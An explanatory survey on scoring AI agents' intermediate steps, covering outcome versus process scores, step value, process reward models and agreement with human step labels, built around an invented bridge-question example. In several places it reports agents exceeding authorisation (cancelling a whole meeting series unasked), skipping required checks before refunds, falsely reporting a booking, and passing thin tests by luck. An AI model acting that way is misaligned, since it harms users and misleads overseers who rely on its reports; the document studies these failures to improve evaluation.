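# Scoring the intermediate reasoning of AI agents: step value, evidence grounding and dependence on outside help

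## What is an agent's trajectory, and why score it apart from the answer?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons about a task, takes an action such as searching the web or calling another piece of software, reads the result, and repeats this until it gives an answer or stops. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) credits the prompting method ReAct with giving the loop its usual form, in which reasoning and action alternate. Evaluators mostly grade agents on the outcome, such as whether the answer matches a reference, the software tests pass, or the database holds the right booking. Other methods grade the trajectory, which is the sequence of steps that led to the outcome. They assess what each step contributed, whether the agent's claims rest on evidence it found, and how much help it needed.

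In an invented example, a user asks an agent how old the designer of the Kessel Bridge was when the bridge opened. The agent can search the web and open pages, and it finishes in six steps.

| Step | Reasoning | Action | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The designer's name comes first. | Search "Kessel Bridge designer" | Links to a city archive page and a travel blog |
| 2 | The archive is the better source. | Open the archive page | Designer: Ada Lorne. Work began in 1927; the bridge opened on 14 June 1931. |
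| 3 | Lorne's date of birth is still missing. | Search "Ada Lorne born" | Links to an encyclopedia entry and a museum biography |
| 4 | The encyclopedia should have a date. | Open the encyclopedia entry | Ada Lorne, painter, born 1902. No mention of bridges. |
| 5 | This is a different person. | Open the museum biography | Ada Lorne, engineer of the Kessel Bridge, born 3 March 1889 |
| 6 | March 1889 to June 1931 is 42 years. | Answer "42", citing the archive page and the museum biography | The run ends |

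Each row is a step, meaning a piece of reasoning and the action it leads to. The trajectory is all the rows together, including what the environment returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls the trajectory a "transcript" or "trace".

Researchers divide that record into units of different sizes. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a step consists of a thought, a tool call and an observation, as in the log above. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts each message from the model as one step. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses longer "spans", each a stretch of work towards one local aim, so steps 3 to 5 above would probably form a single span. The percentage of bad steps in a trajectory is therefore a different quantity from the percentage of bad spans.

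### Two meanings of scaffolding

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or, by many authors, the harness, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and control loop. *Harness Engineering* (2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms and shows how much this software varies, from the 100 lines of Python that make up the scaffold of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code, a commercial product with a permission system and plugins. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* points out that the software keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents during a run, so the distinction some authors draw between a "scaffold" that developers assemble beforehand and a "harness" that executes the run is not valid. An evaluation harness is separate software that wraps a whole agent to run it against test tasks.

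The scaffold does part of the agent's work, so, as Anthropic notes, a score for "an agent" always measures the model and scaffold together.

Scaffolding can also mean the support a teacher gives a pupil who cannot yet manage alone. *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way in its "Scaffolded Capability Assessment", where the agent receives the opening part of a known solution and has to finish the task. That kind of help is called guidance, and it covers hints, named methods and partial solutions. Telling the bridge agent that two people share the name Ada Lorne is guidance, whereas giving it a better search tool changes its scaffold.

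### Four combinations of path and answer

An outcome score depends only on the final answer or the final state of the environment. The most common is the pass rate, or Pass@1, the share of tasks an agent gets right on one attempt. The final state matters because an agent's closing message can be false. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A process score rates the steps or the trajectory as a whole. The two scores can differ, and variations on the bridge task give one example of each combination.

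| | Sound path | Unsound path |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The log above: 42, from two relevant pages | The museum page fails to load. The agent supplies 1889 from memory and answers 42. |
| **Wrong answer** | The museum page misprints the birth year as 1898, and the agent answers 33. | The agent takes the painter for the engineer and answers 29. |

An outcome score gives both cells in a row the same mark. It also passes a run in which two mistakes cancel, such as taking 1927 as the opening year and misremembering the birth year as 1885. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists cancelling mistakes and memorisation among the cases that answer accuracy cannot distinguish from sound reasoning.

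Coding agents sometimes reach right answers by bad routes. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs whose final code passed the tests. It compared each run with a map of other passing runs on the same task and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", marked by blind retries, missing checks or edits that broke things and then repaired them. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Not all of the 122 Lucky Passes were due to luck, since 15 were valid solutions by an uncommon route. Another 41 were partial fixes that passed because the tests were too thin, and better tests would have caught them without anyone looking at the path.

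Agents often answer search benchmark questions from memory. BrowseComp is a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, and *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of them without a search tool in at least one of four attempts. Even with tools, more than half of the agents' queries started from names or facts that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning. On new questions written to depend on events from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% without tools. Recall is enough for a user who only wants the engineer's age, but it misleads someone who reads the score as a measure of searching ability, and it doesn't help a user whose question lies just outside what the model remembers. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes such a run, in which a Wikipedia lookup for the oldest hospital returned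 nothing, the agent filled in the wrong hospital from memory, and it then searched competently for charging stations near that building.

Mistakes matter more when an agent's actions change the world, because, as Fan and colleagues observe, it cannot backtrack from a sent email or a deleted file the way it can from a slip in algebra. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects on 201 office tasks with 11 models. In a typical failure, the agent cancels the one meeting the user named and then the whole recurring series. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user had not authorised. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and the test for success was empty. On the unambiguous tasks the figure is 4.1%, which is a fairer estimate of how often a success score misses unauthorised changes.

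Some bad steps don't affect the result. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, an agent can refund the correct amount without first running the required eligibility check, and the customer receives the same reply either way. A grader that reads only the request and the reply can't tell these runs apart. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success". They studied three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs it had counted as successes. A judge model (a language model prompted to grade another model's work) identified the violations, and the range is wide enough that the definition of a violation must matter a good deal. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) counts it as a violation when an agent adds two prices in its written reply without calling the compulsory calculator,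 even when the sum is right, though few people would consider that as serious as an unchecked refund.

Outcome scores lose information about failures too. Wang and colleagues had experts annotate 2,790 trajectories from research agents. Nearly all the failed runs (97.3%) contained at least one error span, but only 17.4% of the spans in those runs were errors. Some of the successful runs (36.9%) also contained an error. The errors occurred mainly near the end: 2.9% of retrieval spans were faulty, compared with 60.5% of spans where the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those where it wrote up the answer. In the bridge task, an agent might complete five good steps, then wrongly subtract from 1927, the year work began, and answer 38. The annotation rules account for some of this pattern, since they mark a span as an error if it repeats or finalises an earlier mistake, and they excuse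 a failed search. Even so, a developer can't tell from a score of zero whether to fix the agent's searching or its decisions.

Other failures are outside the agent's control. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add the item to the basket. Their verifier gives the agent full credit for process and a failing score for outcome. They keep the two scores separate because a combined score would either reward effort that left the user with nothing or penalize the agent for the login wall.

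### The case for scoring outcomes alone

Outcome scores dominate for good reasons. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* criticises them but concedes that they are simple, objective and comparable across models. An evaluator needs only one reference answer or one set of tests, with no theory of what a good step looks like. Disputes are quick to settle because the evaluator can check the result directly, for example by looking for a reservation in the database.

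The stronger reason is that an agent may take a valid route nobody foresaw. Anthropic reports that agents regularly do this, which made checking for particular tool calls in a particular order too rigid in practice, and it advises evaluators to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Suppose the museum biography also gives the bridge's opening date. An agent that went straight there could answer correctly in two steps, but a checker that required the archive page would mark it down for taking the shorter route. The same problem occurred with a method designed to tolerate variety, as the 15 valid but unusual solutions among Sahoo and colleagues' Lucky Passes show.

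Better outcome scores can also catch some of the errors that outcome scoring is criticized for missing. The evaluator in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) doesn't prescribe a sequence of steps, but it compares the whole final database with the expected one across 507 business tasks, so it catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. Such a comparison would also catch a cancelled meeting series. It would miss the skipped eligibility check and the birth year given from memory, and the case for process scoring is strongest for errors like these, which leave the final state correct.

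Outcome scores can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that includes reproducing numerical results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after a researcher at Anthropic fixed several such faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. Anthropic deals with unfair grading by reading the transcripts, which is process evaluation by hand.

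### Three questions and two uses

"Was the path sound?" runs together three questions that need different measurements.

Steps differ in how much they help the agent succeed. Nearly all the progress here came from opening the museum biography at step 5, while opening the painter's entry at step 4 contributed little. Step value measures this as the probability that the agent will eventually succeed from the point a step has reached. Process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, are the usual tool for estimating step quality.

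Evidence grounding is the degree to which sources the agent obtained during the run support its claims. In this example, a grounding check would test whether the museum page gives 1889. Some benchmarks report a grounded success rate, which counts a right answer only when the evidence supports it. The US standards institute NIST is developing automatic grounding checks in *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*. It argues that users need to see what an agent found and how it supports the conclusion before they can trust the output.

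Independence concerns how much outside help an agent needs. Two agents may both fail the bridge task, one because it never finds the designer's name and the other because it confuses the two Lornes. A single hint would be enough for the second agent to succeed, while the first might need most of the solution. Chen and colleagues express this difference as a minimum hint rate, the smallest share of a reference solution that an agent must see to succeed reliably.

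A step's scores for value, grounding and independence can differ. If an agent correctly recalls 1889 when the museum page fails to load, the step is valuable because success is now almost certain, and the agent needed no guidance, but its claim is still ungrounded.

What counts as a good score also depends on whether it is used to measure an agent, in order to compare it with others or find its weak points, or to train one, in which case the score determines which behaviour is reinforced. For training, Fan and colleagues value step scores because they allow finer credit assignment, the division of responsibility for an outcome among the steps that led to it. Outcome scores are coarser. Sahoo and colleagues note that common collections of training runs for coding agents keep whatever passed the tests, so a run that reached a working fix by luck becomes an example to imitate, just like a careful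 one. But a faulty process score is also more dangerous in training than in measurement. An evaluator who knows that a scorer undervalues unusual routes can allow for this when reading the results, whereas training on those scores will teach the agent to avoid such routes.

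## How is a value assigned to a single step?

A step's score can measure correctness, step value or progress. A step is correct if it is right in itself, for instance if its claim is true and follows from what came before. Step value, as before, is the probability of eventual success from that point. Progress is how much the step changed that probability. Authors use "process reward" for all three, so to interpret a step score of 0.7, readers need to know which quantity the scorer learned to predict.

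Value and progress have standard definitions in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Let s be the situation (the task plus everything the agent has done and read so far), a the next step, and r the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

- Action value: Q(s, a) = E[r | s, a], the expected outcome if the agent takes step a and then carries on as usual.
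- Value: V(s) = E[Q(s, a)], the average of Q over the steps the agent might take in situation s.
- Advantage: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), how much better step a is than the agent's average choice.

Since r is either 0 or 1, an expected outcome is a probability of success. Step value corresponds to Q and progress to A. Both depend on which agent takes the remaining steps, because a strong agent may be likely to succeed from a position where a weak one is almost certain to fail.

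### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to value the first three steps of a second agent's attempt at the bridge task. The evaluator restarts the agent ten times after each step, lets every copy run to the end, and counts the right answers. These continuations are called rollouts.

| Point | What the agent has just done | Successful rollouts | Estimated value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
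| Start | Nothing yet | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | |
| After step 1 | Opened the museum biography: Lorne, engineer, born 3 March 1889 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| After step 2 | Opened the travel blog, which also names Lorne as the designer | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0 |
| After step 3 | Opened the archive page and noted 1927, when work began, as the opening year | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

Step 2 is correct but contributes nothing. Step 3 is a mistake, but the agent can still recover from it: in two of the ten rollouts, it rereads the archive page, notices the right date and answers 42. A correctness scorer would mark step 3 wrong, while a value scorer would give it 0.2. An agent that always rereads its sources before answering might succeed nine times in ten from the same point, so the same mistake would barely lower its chance of success.

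Ten rollouts give only a rough estimate. The standard error of a difference between two success rates is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n. For step 1 that is √(0.4 × 0.6/10 + 0.7 × 0.3/10) = √0.045, or about 0.21. The gain of 0.3 is therefore only 1.4 standard errors from zero, too little to establish that opening the museum page helped. The loss of 0.5 at step 3 is better supported, with a standard error of 0.19. Reducing the standard error for step 1 to 0.05 would take 180 rollouts from each point, each with its own searches and page visits. An error in the success rate between two steps also affects the values of both. If the seven successes after step 1 were partly luck, step 1 looks better than it was and step 2 looks worse.

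### From human labels to rollouts

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison between grading steps and grading answers. The DeepMind team trained two kinds of scorer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. For the first, every step of a solution got the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. For the second, annotators marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct and the rest incorrect. The first scorer is a value estimator, since after each step it predicts whether the solution will end well, while the second predicts correctness.

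The two approaches had similar error rates on final answers. When a reward model chose among candidate solutions, models trained on final answers were wrong 16.6% of the time, and models trained to imitate human solutions were wrong 14.8% of the time. Their reasoning differed more, with mistakes in 12.4% of the correctly answered solutions from the best model trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based model. But annotators disagreed considerably about these mistakes. The 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and the 3.8% could be as high as 7.1% if one annotator was enough.

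Uesato and colleagues were also surprised to find that the outcome-trained scorer agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from. They warn that this may be specific to the dataset. A plausible reason is that in short arithmetic problems a valid step nearly always leads to the right answer, so a step's value and its correctness are almost the same.

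*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison on MATH, a set of much harder problems. Its dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human judgements on the steps of 75,000 solutions, whereas Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 judgements. Annotators labelled each step positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. A neutral step was correct and reasonable, and a positive step also had to move the solution forward, so opening the travel blog would be neutral. In an early phase, annotators extended solutions one step at a time and often got stuck in long sequences of neutral steps that made almost no progress.

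The researchers tested each scorer by having it pick the best of many candidate solutions to each problem. The step-trained scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It beat both the outcome-trained scorer and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for the majority vote.

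That comparison was not fair because the two scorers had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their large step scorer supplied the labels instead of annotators, and every new scorer learned from the same solutions. Step labels produced better scorers than outcome labels at every amount of data. The trend also suggested that the DeepMind result was a near tie because a few step labels lead to about the same performance as many outcome labels.

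Human labels on this scale are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, which is step value. A "completer" model finishes the solution eight times from each step, and the results become a label in one of two ways:

- Soft estimate: the share of the completions that reach the right answer.
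- Hard estimate: 1 if at least one completion reaches it, and 0 otherwise.

They trained on hard labels because these fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline. However, hard labels identify only the steps from which the completer almost never succeeds. In the bridge example, the soft estimates are 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, but all four hard estimates are 1, including the one after the misread date. With eight completions, a step from which the completer succeeds one time in five still gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%.

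The scorer still improved accuracy slightly, even though it was trained without human step labels. When it chose among 256 solutions by the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy on the 500 MATH problems was 47.0%, compared with 45.3% for an outcome-trained scorer and 45.4% for majority voting.

Value doesn't isolate a step's contribution, because it also reflects the good position left by earlier steps. Step 2 in the bridge example has a value of 0.7 although it added nothing. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes scoring the change in the probability of success instead, and measuring that change with a separate model, the "prover", which continues from each point in place of the model that wrote the steps. If the prover always fails or always succeeds, its success rate never changes and every step shows zero progress, however good it was. A useful prover must therefore be strong enough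 to make use of a helpful step, but weak enough that it sometimes fails without one.

Searching with a scorer trained to predict this kind of progress was more than 8% more accurate than searching with outcome scorers, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. However, a progress score is relative to the prover, so two evaluators with different provers can disagree about a step without either being wrong.

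### Why an agent's actions often have no clear correctness

All of this work concerned mathematics, where a careful reader can usually tell whether a line follows from the one before. An agent's actions are harder to judge that way. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then returns with the back button. The click was a poor decision, but it did almost no harm. Another agent must leave the page to log in before it can post a comment, although leaving looks like a move away from the goal. Different actions can also be equally good, such as typing straight into a search box or clicking on it first.

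*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the usual conclusion that one has to estimate the correctness of an agent's action from eventual outcomes. Search makes scoring harder because, as *PRO-Step* (2026) points out, a step that mixes reasoning with retrieval can be logically valid but unsupported by the passages the agent found. A scorer therefore has to check both the step's logic and its support in those passages.

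Some agent steps are plainly wrong. A program can check that a tool call has arguments of the right type, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* builds its method on such checks. A refund issued without the required eligibility check is wrong whatever happens next. Value is a worse guide than a direct check in that case, because if the refund goes through and the outcome test passes, the rollouts succeed just as often and the violation does not reduce measured progress.

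Rollouts are also harder to run for agents than for mathematical solutions. A mathematical solution is text, so a model can resume it from any step. To resume an agent's run, the evaluator must restore the website, files and database to their state at that step, which is feasible in a simulator but often impossible on a live site.

### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Xi and colleagues built a scorer for agents around two quantities. "Promise" is the action value Q, and "progress" is the advantage A. In their tasks each action has a predictable effect and the reward arrives only at the end. Under those conditions the value of a situation equals the action value of the step that led to it, so progress becomes a simple difference:

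A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

This is the subtraction in the bridge table. The scorer outputs a single number Mₜ for each step t, and training compares it with a label Q̂ₜ by means of two penalties:

- Promise: ½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)²
- Progress: ((Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁))²

The total is the promise penalty plus β times the progress penalty, with β set to 1 in the experiments.

Xi and colleagues argue that promise alone doesn't account for necessary detours such as the login page. This is not entirely convincing, since the true probability of success doesn't fall when an agent goes to log in, and an accurate value scorer would rate the step accordingly. The progress penalty contains no information about success that the promise penalty lacks, but it changes which errors are penalized most. A scorer that is 0.1 too high at every step incurs no progress penalty, while one that is 0.1 too high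 at one step and 0.1 too low at the next is penalized for the full gap of 0.2. This makes sense for a scorer that has to tell good moves from bad ones, and performance did drop when the researchers removed the progress penalty.

The labels come from complete runs, with no restarts from intermediate steps. The method, temporal-difference learning with generalised advantage estimation, starts from the scorer's current prediction for a step and adds the later changes in its predictions, with less weight on more distant ones. The final step takes the actual outcome as its label. If future rewards are not discounted, the label for an earlier step is

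Q̂ₜ = Mₜ + λ(Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ) + λ²(Mₜ₊₂ − Mₜ₊₁) + …

where λ is 0.95 and the outcome replaces the last prediction. Suppose the scorer currently predicts 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 after the first three steps of the bridge run, and the agent then gives a wrong answer at step 4. The label for step 2 is 0.7 + 0.95 × (0.2 − 0.7) + 0.95² × (0 − 0.2), or about 0.04. The labels for steps 1 and 3 are about 0.08 and 0.01. One failed run therefore pulls down the scores of all its steps, including the good ones. The scorer can recover sensible values only by learning from many runs, in some of which a similar first step ends in success. Xi and colleagues collected 16 runs per task.

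The tests of the scorer used WebShop (a simulated online shop), BabyAI (a grid world with doors and keys) and TextCraft (a crafting game based on Minecraft recipes). In beam search, the agent proposes several next steps from each position, the scorer rates them, and the search continues only from the highest-rated ones. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with eight positions kept and eight steps proposed from each. BabyAI figures are average rewards and the others are success rates, all out of 100.

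| Scorer guiding the search | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, agent fine-tuned on its own successes | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| Outcome scorer | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Value scorer without the progress term | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM's advantage is large on WebShop and TextCraft and negligible on BabyAI. However, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, its best TextCraft score was 32.9, the same as the fine-tuned agent's score without search. Each test set has 100 tasks or fewer, so differences of two or three points mean little.

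Xi and colleagues also report that AgentPRM is eight times as compute-efficient as the other scorers when the agent completes many runs and the scorer picks one. But they represent each run only by the score of its last step, when the agent has nearly finished, so the scorer is in effect judging an outcome. Beam search is a better test of step scoring because it uses the intermediate scores.

The comparison with rollout labels has a similar limitation. In the widest search, AgentPRM scored 76.0 on WebShop and 89.8 on BabyAI, while scorers trained on rollout labels reached 70.5 and 88.3. The rollouts also used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. But the rollout labels were hard labels, which mark a step as 1 if any of its 16 continuations succeeds. A step whose continuations each have a one-in-five chance of success therefore gets a 1 about 97% of the time.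 The experiment shows that the new labels beat this crude use of rollouts, but not how they compare with labels that average the outcomes of the continuations.

### Web-Shepherd: scoring against a checklist

Beam search suits a simulated shop, where an agent can try an action and go back. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) addresses tasks where actions can't be undone. For example, an agent that tries eight ways to book a flight before picking the best one may buy eight non-refundable tickets. So the paper's scorer rates candidate actions before the agent executes any of them.

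It works in two stages. From the user's instruction, the scorer first writes a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. For each candidate action it then writes a short assessment and judges every subgoal as "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". With L subgoals, the score is

r = (1/L) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

where the probabilities are those the model assigns to each word, and the result is an average over several generated assessments. To train the scorer, Kim and colleagues collected human demonstrations of web tasks, had GPT-4o derive checklists from them, and paired each human action with rejected alternatives from other models.

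A checklist for the bridge task might have four items: identify the designer, find the date of birth, find the opening date and state the age. Once the agent has read the museum biography, two items are complete and the score is 0.5. Opening the travel blog doesn't change the score. If the agent then wrongly records 1927 as the opening year and the scorer misses the error, the scorer marks the third item "Yes" and the score rises to 0.75, even though the chance of success falls to 0.2. A checklist score measures how much of a plan appears complete, so it tracks step value only if the plan is right and the scorer judges each item correctly.

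To test scorers of this kind, Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench, which has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Each step pairs one good action with four rejected ones, and the scorer should rank the good action first. On the part drawn from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd ranked it first in 95.7% of steps, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4o with the same reference checklists. Web-Shepherd got every step right in 85% of tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. The gap is large, but the task-level scores in this part are all multiples of five points, which suggests that it contains only about 20 tasks. On the larger part, from the Mind2Web dataset, the share of tasks with every step right was between 51% and 61%.

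The scores also helped agents complete tasks. On 165 WebArena tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 23.6% of the time by itself and 34.6% when Web-Shepherd chose among five candidate actions at each step. When GPT-4o-mini chose instead, the rate was 24.2% with a checklist and 15.8% without one. Much of the benefit of a checklist therefore depends on a scorer trained to use it.

The most common errors Kim and colleagues saw were the scorer giving a low score to scrolling when the next screen would have shown the needed information, misreading what earlier actions had done, and inventing subgoals, such as using a filter that the website did not have. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WebArbiter*, consider checklists brittle when a page's layout or meaning changes. Their scorer instead derives criteria from the task and the current page, compares two candidate actions and picks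 the better one. In search, it beat Web-Shepherd by up to 6.4 percentage points (7.2 according to the abstract in the conference proceedings). Because this comparison has no fixed scale, it shows which action is better but not how close the agent is to finishing. Checklists remain in use. *WebOperator* (2025) adopts Web-Shepherd's formula to guide a tree search, with one general model both writing and judging the checklist.

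### Combining step scores

To compare whole runs, an evaluator has to combine each run's step scores into a single score. The table applies four rules for doing this to three invented runs, in which each step score is the probability that the step is correct.

| Run | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Two steps at 0.95 and one at 0.50 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
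| Nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 | 9-step total plus error: 8.6 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The sum tends to be higher for long runs, and both the sum and the average rank the run with an almost certain error above the short run with a doubtful step. The product is the probability that every step is correct, provided that each score is conditional on the earlier steps being correct. It is low for the run with the error, but it also shrinks as steps are added, so ten good steps score below three mixed ones. The minimum is also low for the run with the error and doesn't depend on length, but it reflects only the worst step. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, and did best with the product when they counted neutral steps as positive. *Math-Shepherd* uses the minimum.

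Those rules suit correctness scores. Step values are successive forecasts of the same event, so multiplying them makes no sense, and the last forecast is based on the most information. It makes sense to add progress scores. In the bridge example, 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is the change from 0.4 at the start to 0.2 after step 3. Taking the minimum of step values is riskier for agents than for mathematics, because it gives a low score to an agent that took a wrong turn, noticed and recovered fully.

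### Learning step scores from outcomes alone

The minimum rule can also be used to train a scorer. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to learn which steps are wrong using only whether each final answer was right, without human step labels or rollouts. They object to two common ways of assigning credit to steps. Adding or averaging step scores gives every step equal credit, and rollouts score a step by what tends to happen afterwards, which can differ from whether the step is correct.

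Their alternative treats a solution as correct only if every step is correct. The scorer estimates, for each opening portion of a solution, the probability pₜ that it already contains an error. A right final answer implies that no portion contains an error, and a wrong one implies that at least one does. The obvious training method, matching the largest pₜ to the outcome, failed in preliminary tests. Because the last portion is the whole solution, the scorer learned to judge only that portion and gave meaningless values for the others, which made it an outcome scorer again.

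Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which suspicious portions count for more:

p̂ = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Training pushes p̂ towards 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones. For a four-step solution with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 and the plain average is 0.48. The weighted average is 0.85 with α = 0.2 and 0.61 with α = 1. Every step keeps some weight, so the early ones still affect the result.

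The main experiments used α = 1, which makes the method closer to plain averaging than its name suggests. Since each pₜ lies between 0 and 1, no portion can have more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. Training is mathematically guaranteed to find the true labels only when α is small enough, and the researchers acknowledge a trade-off between the theory and what works in practice.

The researchers tested the scorer on ProcessBench, which measures how well a scorer finds the first error in a mathematical solution. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, its average F1 score, which balances finding errors against passing correct solutions, was 40.2. The best rival scored 38.1, and a scorer trained with Math-Shepherd's hard rollout labels scored 27.8. Two rivals did better on Omni-MATH, one of the benchmark's two hardest parts. When used to choose among candidate solutions, the scorer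 had an average accuracy of 55.2%, one point above the next best. The researchers say that scorers trained on human step labels still perform better.

The experiments cover only mathematics, and their underlying assumption holds less well for agents. Many successful research runs contain errors, and an agent can do everything properly and still fail because it meets a login wall. Jia and colleagues say that their method extends to reasoning that backtracks and corrects itself, which would handle some mistakes that an agent recovers from. But when a login wall causes the failure, training on the outcome would still push the scorer towards marking an error in a run that had none.

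## How well do automatic scorers recognise good and bad steps?

Evaluators test a step scorer by having it and human annotators label the same steps in a set of trajectories, then counting how often the labels agree. Annotators usually judge whether a step was correct and useful, so a scorer that predicts step value can disagree with them and still predict success accurately.

Step accuracy is the share of all steps that the scorer and the annotators label the same way. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which they mark the same step as the first mistake, or agree that there is none. The table applies both measures to a run of the bridge task that ends in the wrong answer. Good steps are labelled +1, neutral steps 0 and bad steps −1.

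| Step | What the agent did | Annotators | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the museum biography and noted 1889 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Opened the travel blog, which added nothing | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | Noted 1927, when work began, as the opening year | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | Subtracted and answered 38 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each scorer matches three of the four labels, for a step accuracy of 75%. Only Scorer A finds the first error, a misread date. Scorer B would instead send a developer to check the subtraction, which is correct.

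Step 4's −1 is debatable, since the arithmetic is sound and only the input is wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem in *ProcessBench* by asking only for the first error. In AgentProcessBench, a benchmark of tool-using agents, Fan and colleagues carry a −1 over to every later step that depends on the mistake, until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated subtask.

### Agreement with human labels

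AgentProcessBench contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps, which five models produced on 200 tasks in question answering, web research, tool use and customer service. A step scores +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect (such as following a valid link that turns out to be dead), and −1 if it is wrong or harmful.

Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because good steps are common and two people guessing would often both choose +1. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The reported κ of 0.767 implies a chance agreement of about 53%. The annotators could also see suggested labels from three models, which may have increased their agreement.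 A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions and matched 84.1% of the original labels, so the effect was probably small.

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as scorers. LLaMA-3.2-3B had the lowest step accuracy (35.3%) and first-error accuracy (37.5%), and Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode had the highest (81.6% and 65.8%). Based on the published label shares, about 63% of the steps are labelled +1, so a scorer that called every step good would have beaten eight of the 20 models on step accuracy.

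*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests judge models on computer-use runs of up to hundreds of steps. It uses macro-F1, which is harder to inflate by calling every step good. Macro-F1 combines precision (how many of the scorer's uses of a label are right) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds) into a score for each label, then averages those scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On AgentProcessBench, a scorer that calls every step good would get a macro-F1 of only about 0.26.

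Even the strongest models in the test called too many steps good, and they had the most trouble with neutral steps. A step such as opening a page is hard to label because its usefulness often depends on what the agent does with the page later. Judging is even harder without seeing the surrounding steps. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, a judge that rated each screenshot separately passed 188 criteria that the human graders had failed, compared with 79 for a judge that saw the whole trajectory.

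The share of good steps is also a poor way to rank agents. Of the five models that produced the trajectories, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of good steps, because it stopped early on hard tasks, before making many mistakes.

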